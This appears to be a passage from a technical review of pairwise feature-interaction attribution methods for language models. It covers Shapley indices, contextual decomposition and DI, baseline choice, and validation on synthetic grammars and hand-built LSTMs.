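The correlation in GPT-2 is weak, although the paper calls it strong. Even at −0.09, syntactic distance accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the ranks. Such small correlations reach significance because there are many pairs. With about 1,500 independent pairs, −0.05 is enough. The correlation has the same sign in all 15 groups, which is better evidence of a real tendency than its size in any one group, although the groups share sentences and aren't independent.

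Singhvi and colleagues see their GPT-2 results as agreeing with the 2020 finding for LSTMs. The trend is in the same direction, and both studies compared pairs at equal word distance. But Saphra and Lopez plotted means without reporting a correlation, so we can't tell whether the trend was stronger in the LSTM. The measures also differ, since word removal counts the flattening that CD largely absorbs. Their agreement makes it less likely that the LSTM trend came from CD's rules, but phrase frequency could still explain it, since neither study controlled for frequency when testing for syntax.

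The further claim that models trained to predict the next word handle syntax more consistently than masked models is less secure. It rests on one transformer of each kind and the earlier LSTM. In a 2024 version of the same work, Singhvi and colleagues reported negative correlations in both models and stronger ones in BERT, particularly for tokens further apart, and concluded instead that masked models rely more on syntax. They cut sentences at 50 tokens in that version and at 20 in the 2025 version, where they don't comment on the reversal. Because the result reversed between versions, it probably depends on details of the procedure, and it needs replication on more models.

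### Idioms and speech sounds

The 2025 study also tested the prediction that Saphra and Lopez had illustrated with "piece of cake". An automatic tagger marked multiword expressions in the text as strong if their words lose their usual meaning, as in "close call", or weak if the words keep that meaning but occur together in a similar way, as in "near miss".

In both models, tokens from the same expression interacted more than the average pair at the same distances, and tokens from strong expressions interacted more than those from weak ones. The effect was larger when the model predicted a nearby token. In the 2024 version, GPT-2 showed a clear effect only at longer distances.

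The comparison between strong and weak expressions is the most informative part because it addresses the objection that idioms might score highly only because their words often occur together. Singhvi and colleagues conclude that meaning, not just co-occurrence, drives the interaction. This is plausible, but they didn't match individual expressions for frequency or compare literal and idiomatic uses of the same words.

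For speech, the researchers used wav2vec 2.0, a speech recognition model, on about 20 minutes of English recordings, with silence as the baseline. Speech is useful here because phonetics predicts where interactions should occur. The sound of a vowel depends heavily on the consonants around it, while many consonants are recognisable on their own. A model that identifies speech sounds should therefore combine neighbouring stretches of audio more at a boundary between a consonant and a vowel than at one between two consonants.

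The scores matched this prediction. Consonants that resemble vowels, such as the first sound in "universe", also tended to interact more with their neighbours than sounds such as "p", which briefly block the air. The pattern wasn't perfect, and the boundaries between sounds are approximate because the mouth moves continuously. Still, the prediction comes from how people produce speech and not from another attribution method, so this check is more independent than most.

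### Interaction trees

In 2020, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues had already applied word removal to LSTMs in *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models*, using it to build a tree of interactions for a sentence, with a padding vector as the baseline. They defined the interaction of two words as the Shapley value of the pair, treated as a single player, minus the Shapley value of each word in a game without the other. Writing out the three Shapley values as sums shows that this equals the Shapley interaction index. The same definition extends to longer phrases, with the whole phrase as one player.

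The method builds the tree up from single words. At each step, it merges the two neighbouring units whose interaction is largest relative to their own contributions and their interactions with the units beside them. The finished tree shows the order of these merges.

Zhang and colleagues compared these trees with syntax trees for models that judge sentiment (SST-2) or grammatical acceptability (CoLA). The table gives F1 scores, which measure how well the phrases in the two trees match, on a scale from 0 to 100:

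| Tree | CoLA | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer LSTM | 12.65 | 29.06 |
| BERT | 36.06 | 17.67 |
| Random | 15.12 | 16.32 |
| Always branching to the right | 60.46 | 47.35 |

The LSTM's trees matched syntax worse than random trees on one task and better on the other. Even the better result was far below that of a tree that always branches to the right regardless of the words, a shape that suits English. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the interactions inside these networks have little to do with syntactic structure.

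This result is compatible with the LSTM finding of Saphra and Lopez, although the two seem to conflict. A classifier needs only enough grammar to choose a label, while a language model has to predict every word. For sentiment, the interaction between "not" and "bad" can matter greatly while the rest of the sentence hardly matters. The tests also differ in strictness. Grammatical neighbours can interact slightly more on average in a network whose strongest interactions, taken one by one, almost never form a correct parse.

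The trees are also limited because they can only join neighbours. At each of the first five merges, some non-adjacent pair of units had a stronger relative interaction in 6% to 19% of cases for the LSTM and at most 3% for BERT. DI and the plain pair indices avoid this problem because they can score any two words.

### The cost of averaging

Removing words takes little computation if all other words stay in place. Measuring all pairs in a 20-word sentence requires one run with nothing removed, 20 with one word removed and 190 with two removed, for a total of 211. CD needs 210. The averaged indices require far more because each word can be present or absent independently of the others. Twenty words have $2^{20}$ subsets, about a million, and each additional word doubles the number.

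Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, ran models on every subset only when there were at most 25 inputs, which have about 34 million subsets. (Banzhaf interactions average the second difference with equal weight on every subset.) With more inputs, researchers have to estimate the scores from a sample. Zhang and colleagues found that about 1,000 samples were enough for stable values in short sentences, though BERT needed more than the other networks.

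Pair scores are harder to estimate than scores for single words. Thies and colleagues show that, for one common sampling method, the bound on the variance grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs for single Shapley values, but in proportion to that number for pairs. Adding and subtracting four outputs can also give a result much smaller than the outputs themselves, so modest errors in the outputs may be larger than the result.

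Recent methods reduce the number of runs by fitting a simpler proxy model to a sample of subsets. ProxySPEX, published in 2025, trains decision trees to predict the original model's output from which inputs are present, then calculates the interactions from the trees. Thies and colleagues point out two weaknesses. In the worst case, the calculation takes time proportional to $4^d$ for trees of depth $d$, which forces ProxySPEX to discard terms. The interaction scores also describe the trees, which may differ from the original model.

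Their own method, ProxySHAP, tackles both problems in three steps:

1. It runs the model on a sample of subsets and trains an ensemble of decision trees on the results.
2. It computes the interactions of the trees exactly, by adding up a closed-form contribution from every leaf. This avoids the exponential dependence on depth.
3. Where it is worthwhile, it estimates the interactions in the remaining error, the model's output minus the trees' prediction, and adds them to the score.

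On 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs, ProxySHAP had a lower error than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, an established regression method, often by several orders of magnitude. This error is the sum of squared differences from the true scores, divided by the sum of the squared true scores. In a test on CLIP, a model that compares images with captions, each input had about 60 to 72 parts. An exact calculation for 72 parts would take nearly $5 \times 10^{21}$ runs, but ProxySHAP used between 1,000 and 100,000. With no exact scores to compare against, the researchers judged each method by how well its scores predicted the effect of adding and removing parts. ProxySHAP outperformed ProxySPEX and the regression method designed for this task.

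The third step doesn't always help. For pairs, Thies and colleagues recommend it when there are fewer than 30 inputs or many more runs than inputs. In games of medium size, it helped only above 10,000 runs. A single sentence would usually meet the first condition, but a 160-word review wouldn't. The comparison also slightly favours tree proxies, since many of the tabular models studied were made of trees, but ProxySHAP kept its advantage on other kinds of models, including text models.

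In *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2026) use a different proxy, a tensor network, which stores a function of many inputs as a chain or tree of small tables of numbers. This structure lets them group subsets by size, so scoring a pair among $n$ inputs takes $4(n-1)$ evaluations of the proxy, or 76 for 20 inputs, plus solving a small system of equations. On tabular data, they report that their method is 25 to 1,000 times as fast as KernelSHAP-IQ at comparable accuracy.

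Their error bound shows that this speed depends on an accurate proxy. If the proxy's output is off by at most $\varepsilon$ on every subset, the pair score is off by at most $4\varepsilon$. An error of 0.01 on every subset would be good enough for many purposes, but it allows an error of 0.04 in the pair score, more than twice the size of the −0.0155 interaction in the one-unit LSTM. Even a good proxy can therefore get the sign of a weak interaction wrong.

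### Sentences with most of their words missing

These approximations make the averages affordable, but they can't make the underlying inputs more natural. Take "asked" and "questions" in "Socrates asked the student trick questions". When $T$ contains only "the", the four inputs are:

- "_ asked the _ _ questions"
- "_ asked the _ _ _"
- "_ _ the _ _ questions"
- "_ _ the _ _ _"

A baseline such as a padding token replaces each removed word, and a model's response to such text may be weak evidence of how it processes the original sentence. The problem is worst for the Shapley-Taylor index. In a 20-word sentence, the index places 71% of its weight on cases where fewer than half of the other words are present, compared with 47% for the Shapley interaction index and 46% for Faith-Shap.

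The same difficulty arises with tabular data. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) explains that when features are correlated, replacing one independently of the others can create unrealistic combinations, so the model has to extrapolate. Choosing replacements that fit the remaining features avoids this, but the score then also reflects the dependence between features. In text, Jin and colleagues' sampling method lies between the two, because it draws realistic surrounding words but still masks the phrase.

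Even in the one-unit LSTM, the way of removing a word has a large effect. Instead of replacing B with a blank, we could delete it, so that the network reads only A and stops. A then keeps its full 0.5568 in memory, because no further step shrinks it:

| Method | Interaction in the cell state | Interaction in the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Replace with a blank | 0.1286 | −0.0155 |
| Delete the word | −0.1497 | −0.1326 |

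The sign in the cell state reverses because the baseline has changed. The network keeps 73% of A's content when it reads B, so B preserves A relative to a blank, where the network keeps 50%, but erases A relative to taking no further step, where 100% remains.

The 2025 paper by Singhvi and colleagues names a baseline for the speech model but not for GPT-2 or BERT. Repeating the syntax test with two or three different baselines would show whether the small correlations in GPT-2 persist.

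### Two meanings of a negative score

Even with a fixed baseline, a negative interaction has two common explanations. Either word may be able to replace the other, or one may cancel the other's effect. Suppose a sentiment model gives "superb" a score of 1, "wonderful" 1 and both together 1, because either word is enough. The second difference is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$. If the model instead gives "good" a score of 1, "hardly" 0 and "hardly good" 0, because "hardly" cancels "good", the second difference is also $0 - 0 - 1 + 0 = -1$.

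Oh gives a similar example with two features that are random numbers between 0 and 1, where an absent feature takes a random value. One model outputs 1 if at least one feature is above 0.5 (an OR rule), the other only if both are (an AND rule). The OR rule is evaluated with both features high and the AND rule with the first high and the second low:

| Rule | Both fixed | First fixed | Second fixed | Neither fixed | Second difference |
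|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| AND | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The four outputs are enough to tell redundancy from negation, but the subtraction discards that information. Oh instead compares three effects: the feature alone, the feature in its context, and the context without the feature. If the feature has a weaker effect in context than alone, the method checks whether the context alone reproduces at least half of what was lost. If it does, the feature is redundant; otherwise, the context has switched the feature off. In the example with words, "superb" and "good" both have an effect of 1 alone and 0 in context. "Superb" is redundant because its context, "wonderful", also has an effect of 1 alone, whereas "hardly" has an effect of 0 alone and so has switched "good" off.

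Making this distinction for a pair of words requires no extra model outputs, because the second difference already uses all four. Studies that publish only the length of an interaction vector lose even more information. "Not bad", where two words together raise a score, and "superb" with "wonderful", where each makes the other unnecessary, can then have the same positive score. A high average for idioms or grammatical neighbours could therefore come from several different ways of combining words. Reporting the separate outputs for a few typical pairs would help to distinguish them.

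## Testing interaction scores on models with known rules

Most of the evidence for interaction scores comes from comparing them with parse trees, idioms and sentiment labels. These reflect what people expect of language, and a network may process text differently. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output.

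Suppose a classifier judges the verb in "The boys near the cars greet" by comparing it with the nearest noun. A faithful score would show an interaction between "cars" and "greet". A score that linked "boys" and "greet" would match the parse but misdescribe the network, so good agreement with syntax doesn't show that a score is faithful. Poor agreement is also ambiguous, because either the method or the network could be responsible.

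The same problem affects comparisons with human annotation. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) tests eight Gemma 3 language models on prompts in which people had marked pairs of tokens that belong together, such as "negative four", and counts how many of these pairs rank among the model's strongest interactions. A high count shows that the scores make sense to a reader, but nobody knows whether the models combine those tokens.

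### Networks trained to perfection

One way around this is to train a network on a task it can solve only by following a known rule. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, generated strings from formal grammars and made slightly corrupted copies. They trained LSTMs and transformers, each with one layer and 20 hidden units, to tell the originals from the copies, until the models reached 100% accuracy on both training and test strings. They report scores only for the LSTMs and say the transformers gave similar results.

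They used three languages:

- **Identity rule:** the first two symbols are the same, and the rest are random.
- **Dyck-2:** round and square brackets are correctly nested, as in "([])".
- **Palindromes:** the second half of the string mirrors the first, but with a separate set of symbols.

The comparison covered seven methods, including the Shapley interaction index and the Shapley-Taylor index. Group Ablation measures how much the output changes when a baseline replaces both symbols. Archipelago first groups symbols whose effects are not additive, then measures how much the output changes when a group is added to the baseline. The other three methods use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output. One uses it directly, one multiplies it by the input, and Integrated Hessians accumulates it along a path from a baseline to the input.

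Group Ablation and Archipelago don't subtract the symbols' separate effects from the final score, so two symbols that matter independently can score highly without interacting.

To score a method, Jumelet and Zuidema took each symbol that the rule links to another and ranked its interactions with all the other symbols. They converted the rank of the correct partner to a scale from 0 (weakest) to 1 (strongest) and averaged the results. Random scores give about 0.5. The table shows this average relative rank for Dyck-2:

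| Baseline | Group Ablation | Archipelago | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor | Integrated Hessians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | 0.684 | 0.466 | 0.555 | 0.583 | 0.591 |
| Other bracket type | 1.000 | 0.528 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.837 |
| Well-formed strings | 0.916 | 0.250 | 0.921 | 0.876 | 0.723 |
| Corrupted strings | 0.884 | 0.554 | 0.895 | 0.820 | 0.665 |
| Symbols drawn by frequency | 0.822 | – | 0.876 | 0.881 | – |
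| Symbols drawn by frequency at each position | 0.821 | – | 0.885 | 0.906 | – |
| Missing symbols drawn jointly | 0.938 | – | 0.923 | 0.952 | – |
| Drawn to fit the remaining symbols | 0.956 | – | 0.989 | 0.991 | – |

The two methods that use no baseline did poorly here, with 0.413 for the Hessian and 0.542 for the Hessian times input.

The zero vector was also a poor baseline for the other languages. For palindromes, both Shapley indices scored 0.472 with the zero vector, slightly below chance, and at least 0.999 with well-formed strings. For the identity rule, they scored 0.70 and 0.83 with the zero vector, and both scored 1.00 with either well-formed or corrupted strings.

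Archipelago and Integrated Hessians failed on brackets and palindromes, but each scored 1.00 on the identity rule with one of the baselines, so Jumelet and Zuidema's conclusion that both methods consistently fail does not hold for that rule. Archipelago needed corrupted strings as its baseline, probably because adding the two matching symbols repairs a corrupted string but leaves a well-formed one unchanged.

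### Why the baseline mattered so much

The nested brackets show why swapping bracket types works. Suppose the classifier outputs 1 for a well-formed string and 0 otherwise, and take the outer pair in "([])". Changing one bracket to the square type breaks the string, but changing both gives "[[]]", which is well formed, so the second difference is $1 - 0 - 0 + 1 = 2$. For the two opening brackets, swapping the type of either or both breaks the string, so the second difference is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$ and the matching pair ranks higher.

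A zero vector isn't a bracket, so the grammar doesn't determine what the classifier should output when it reads one. We also can't infer that output from perfect accuracy on real strings. With the successful baselines, the classifier mostly reads strings of familiar symbols, for which the grammar determines the right answer.

The bracket swap depends on knowing the rule, and Jumelet and Zuidema point out that it has no obvious counterpart in natural language. Drawing replacements that fit the remaining symbols worked nearly as well for the Shapley indices and needs only the training data. For ordinary text, however, this method would require a second language model.

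Group Ablation's perfect result is puzzling because swapping both brackets of a matching pair leaves the output unchanged, so the paper's formula gives that pair the lowest score, not the highest. The researchers' code may reverse the sign.

### From brackets to English

Jumelet and Zuidema then applied four of the methods to RoBERTa, a transformer, after training it to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. They used sentences of at most 14 tokens and ranked each word's interaction with its parent in an automatic dependency parse:

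| Baseline | Group Ablation | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor | Integrated Hessians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | 0.702 | 0.746 | 0.741 | 0.577 |
| Padding token | 0.757 | 0.668 | 0.708 | 0.516 |
| Tokens drawn by frequency | 0.518 | 0.714 | 0.704 | – |
| Missing tokens drawn jointly | 0.491 | 0.696 | 0.658 | – |

The zero vector, which did badly on brackets, now gave some of the best results. Jumelet and Zuidema call this the attribution generalisation problem, meaning that a method's success on a small artificial task may not predict its success on a large language model. They also consider that the artificial results might carry over, and that RoBERTa might use the parse less than expected. This case study can't show which explanation is right, because it again measures plausibility.

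Several scores are well above the chance level of 0.5, but chance is a weak baseline here because a word's parent is often its neighbour and interactions tend to weaken with distance. In "Socrates asked the student trick questions", a score based only on the distance between two words would reach about 0.68, counting ties as half. The study doesn't control for word distance, so we can't tell how much of the 0.757 reflects syntax.

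The ranks were also lower in longer sentences, with a correlation of −0.38 for Group Ablation with padding. Jumelet and Zuidema find this unsurprising because a longer sentence has more words that could outrank the parent, but their measure already adjusts for the number of words, so random scores would stay near 0.5 at any length. The ranks had a correlation of only 0.14 with RoBERTa's acceptability prediction, which they take as a sign that the model's judgment depends only partly on the extracted structure.

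### LSTMs with known word contributions

Jumelet and Zuidema write that they left out CD because its extensions allow only contiguous groups of words to interact. DI doesn't have this restriction, since Saphra and Lopez apply it to words several positions apart.

In 2019, Arras and colleagues tested CD's single-word scores on tasks with known answers. They trained one-unit LSTMs to add or subtract two numbers hidden among irrelevant inputs. Each number's correct contribution is its own value, except that in subtraction the second number's sign is reversed. They trained 50 networks per task and correlated each method's scores with the two numbers.

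CD passed the addition test with correlations of 0.99997, and three other methods also came close to 1. The subtraction results were very different:

| Method | First number | Second number | Share of credit on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| Gradient times input | 0.979 | −0.988 | 98.3% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, no credit to gates | 0.985 | −0.993 | 99.3% |
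| Leave one out | 0.990 | −0.690 | 25.4% |
| Contextual decomposition | −0.259 | −0.500 | 49.4% |

On average, CD got the wrong sign for the first number. The mean squared gap between the sum of CD's two scores and the network's output was 0.05. Scoring both numbers as zero would give a gap of about 0.04, because the outputs are small. CD's correlations varied widely between networks, with standard deviations of 0.39 and 0.29.

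Arras and colleagues suspect that saturated gates make CD's linearisation inaccurate. A failure to recover the expected contributions could also come partly from CD's rule for sorting products, which defines the inside part. The network has to subtract the second number because another number came first, and CD assigns such joint effects to the outside part.

The researchers regard the test as necessary but not sufficient. In their follow-up, *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019), the version of layer-wise relevance propagation that had passed the test did worse on LSTMs with more memory cells, perhaps because those networks also used their gates to store the numbers.

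Even a perfect result on this test wouldn't validate pair scores. Suppose the numbers are 0.9 and 0.6, so the output is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and the network treats a number on its own as the first one. The second difference is then $0.3 - 0.9 - 0.6 + 0 = -1.2$, a strong interaction. A method that passes the single-number test gives the numbers scores of 0.9 and −0.6, which add up to the output. If its joint score is 0.3, the pair score is zero, and the method misses the interaction.

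### The same answers from different networks

Networks trained to perfect accuracy can compute the same answers on the test strings in different ways. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that known answers from synthetic data can be trusted only in combination with handcrafted models. Hao (2020) had already built such models in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* by setting the weights by hand.

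One of Hao's tasks was to detect whether a string contains certain symbols in order, such as "a" followed later by "b". He solved it in two ways, with one LSTM that keeps counts in its cell state and another that moves between a finite set of states. The two LSTMs classify every string identically, but attribution methods gave very different results for them.

Hao measured this by repeatedly deleting the symbol with the highest score until no target sequence was left. With Integrated Gradients, an average of 47.5% of the string had to be deleted for the counting network and 94.9% for the other network. The best possible result was 42.7%, and random deletion had to remove 96.1%. Hao tested five methods that score single symbols and suggested CD for future work.

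CD computes its scores directly from the gates, so the scores can legitimately differ between networks that give the same answers. Transformers raise the same problem. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that transformers can recognise nested brackets up to a fixed depth with attention patterns that don't balance opening and closing brackets.

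### Planted interactions in recent work

Researchers continued to plant known interactions in 2025 and 2026, but mostly in data other than text. The closest to text is *BaGGLS* (2025), which uses artificial DNA sequences whose labels depend on a set of short patterns called motifs. *BaGGLS* trains five small convolutional networks, computes attribution scores for individual motifs and fits a statistical model to these scores. It then checks how often the known interaction is among the 20 strongest effects, and reports that the method found it robustly. This tests whether interactions can be recovered from single-motif scores across many sequences, whereas DI measures an interaction inside one network on one sentence.

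*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) describes a benchmark built from language models' answers to survey questions under different personas. The benchmark plants interactions by shifting the answers for certain combinations of persona attributes, such as gender identity and sexual orientation, and measures how many of them a method finds. It also includes data with no interactions, where every detection is a false positive. Jumelet and Zuidema's ranking has no such check for false positives, because some pair always ranks first, even if no pairs interact.

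For tabular data, Oh tests each method against both the rule behind the training data and the fitted model, because the model can have interactions that the rule lacks.

Nobody appears to have tested DI this way. Saphra and Lopez planted a rule in their artificial "either ... or" corpus, but they measured DI only between the opening symbol and the span after it. They didn't check whether the pairs that the rule depends on ranked above all others. In the April version, they write that these experiments "illustrate" the measure, which is a fair description.

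### A test for DI

A suitable test needs a rule that a network can't satisfy by adding up separate word contributions. Suppose every text has 12 words, including either "red" or "blue" and either "square" or "circle", in random positions. The label depends on the combination:

| | "square" | "circle" |
|---|---|---|
| **"red"** | positive | negative |
| **"blue"** | negative | positive |

Let $z$ be the logit for the positive class, with the negative class fixed at 0. A network that classifies all four combinations correctly must satisfy

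$$z(\text{red, square}) - z(\text{red, circle}) - z(\text{blue, square}) + z(\text{blue, circle}) > 0$$

because the terms with a plus sign are positive and the others are negative. If the logit were a sum of word contributions, this expression would be zero. A correct network must therefore have an interaction between the two words, and measuring it requires only familiar words as baselines.

Each text should also contain decoys, such as "hot" or "cold" and "day" or "night", which are as frequent as the key words but don't affect the label. Without them, a high DI for the key words could come from their frequency. The remaining eight words are random fillers.

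We would train several LSTMs to perfect accuracy from different random starting weights, then compute DI for all 66 word pairs in each test text, which takes 78 CD runs per text. The key pair should rank first far more often than the 1 in 66 expected by chance, and it should rank above decoy pairs at the same distance. We should also compute DI from the final hidden state, in case the network combines the two words only at the end.

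Running the same calculation on untrained LSTMs would show how much of the ranking comes from the architecture, because these models have not learned to treat "red" and "square" differently from the decoys. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a method explains nothing about the model if its output stays the same after the weights are randomised.

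Another control would be to train networks on labels that depend only on whether the color word is "red" or "blue". The shape word would then be irrelevant, so a pair such as "red" and "square" should no longer stand out. If it did, the second difference of the logits would show whether the network had learned an interaction that the rule doesn't require or DI had produced a false positive.

The second difference would also help interpret a failure on the original rule. If the second difference is large but DI ranks the key pair low, CD may have counted the interaction as part of the two words' separate contributions, as it does with the flattening of the tanh.
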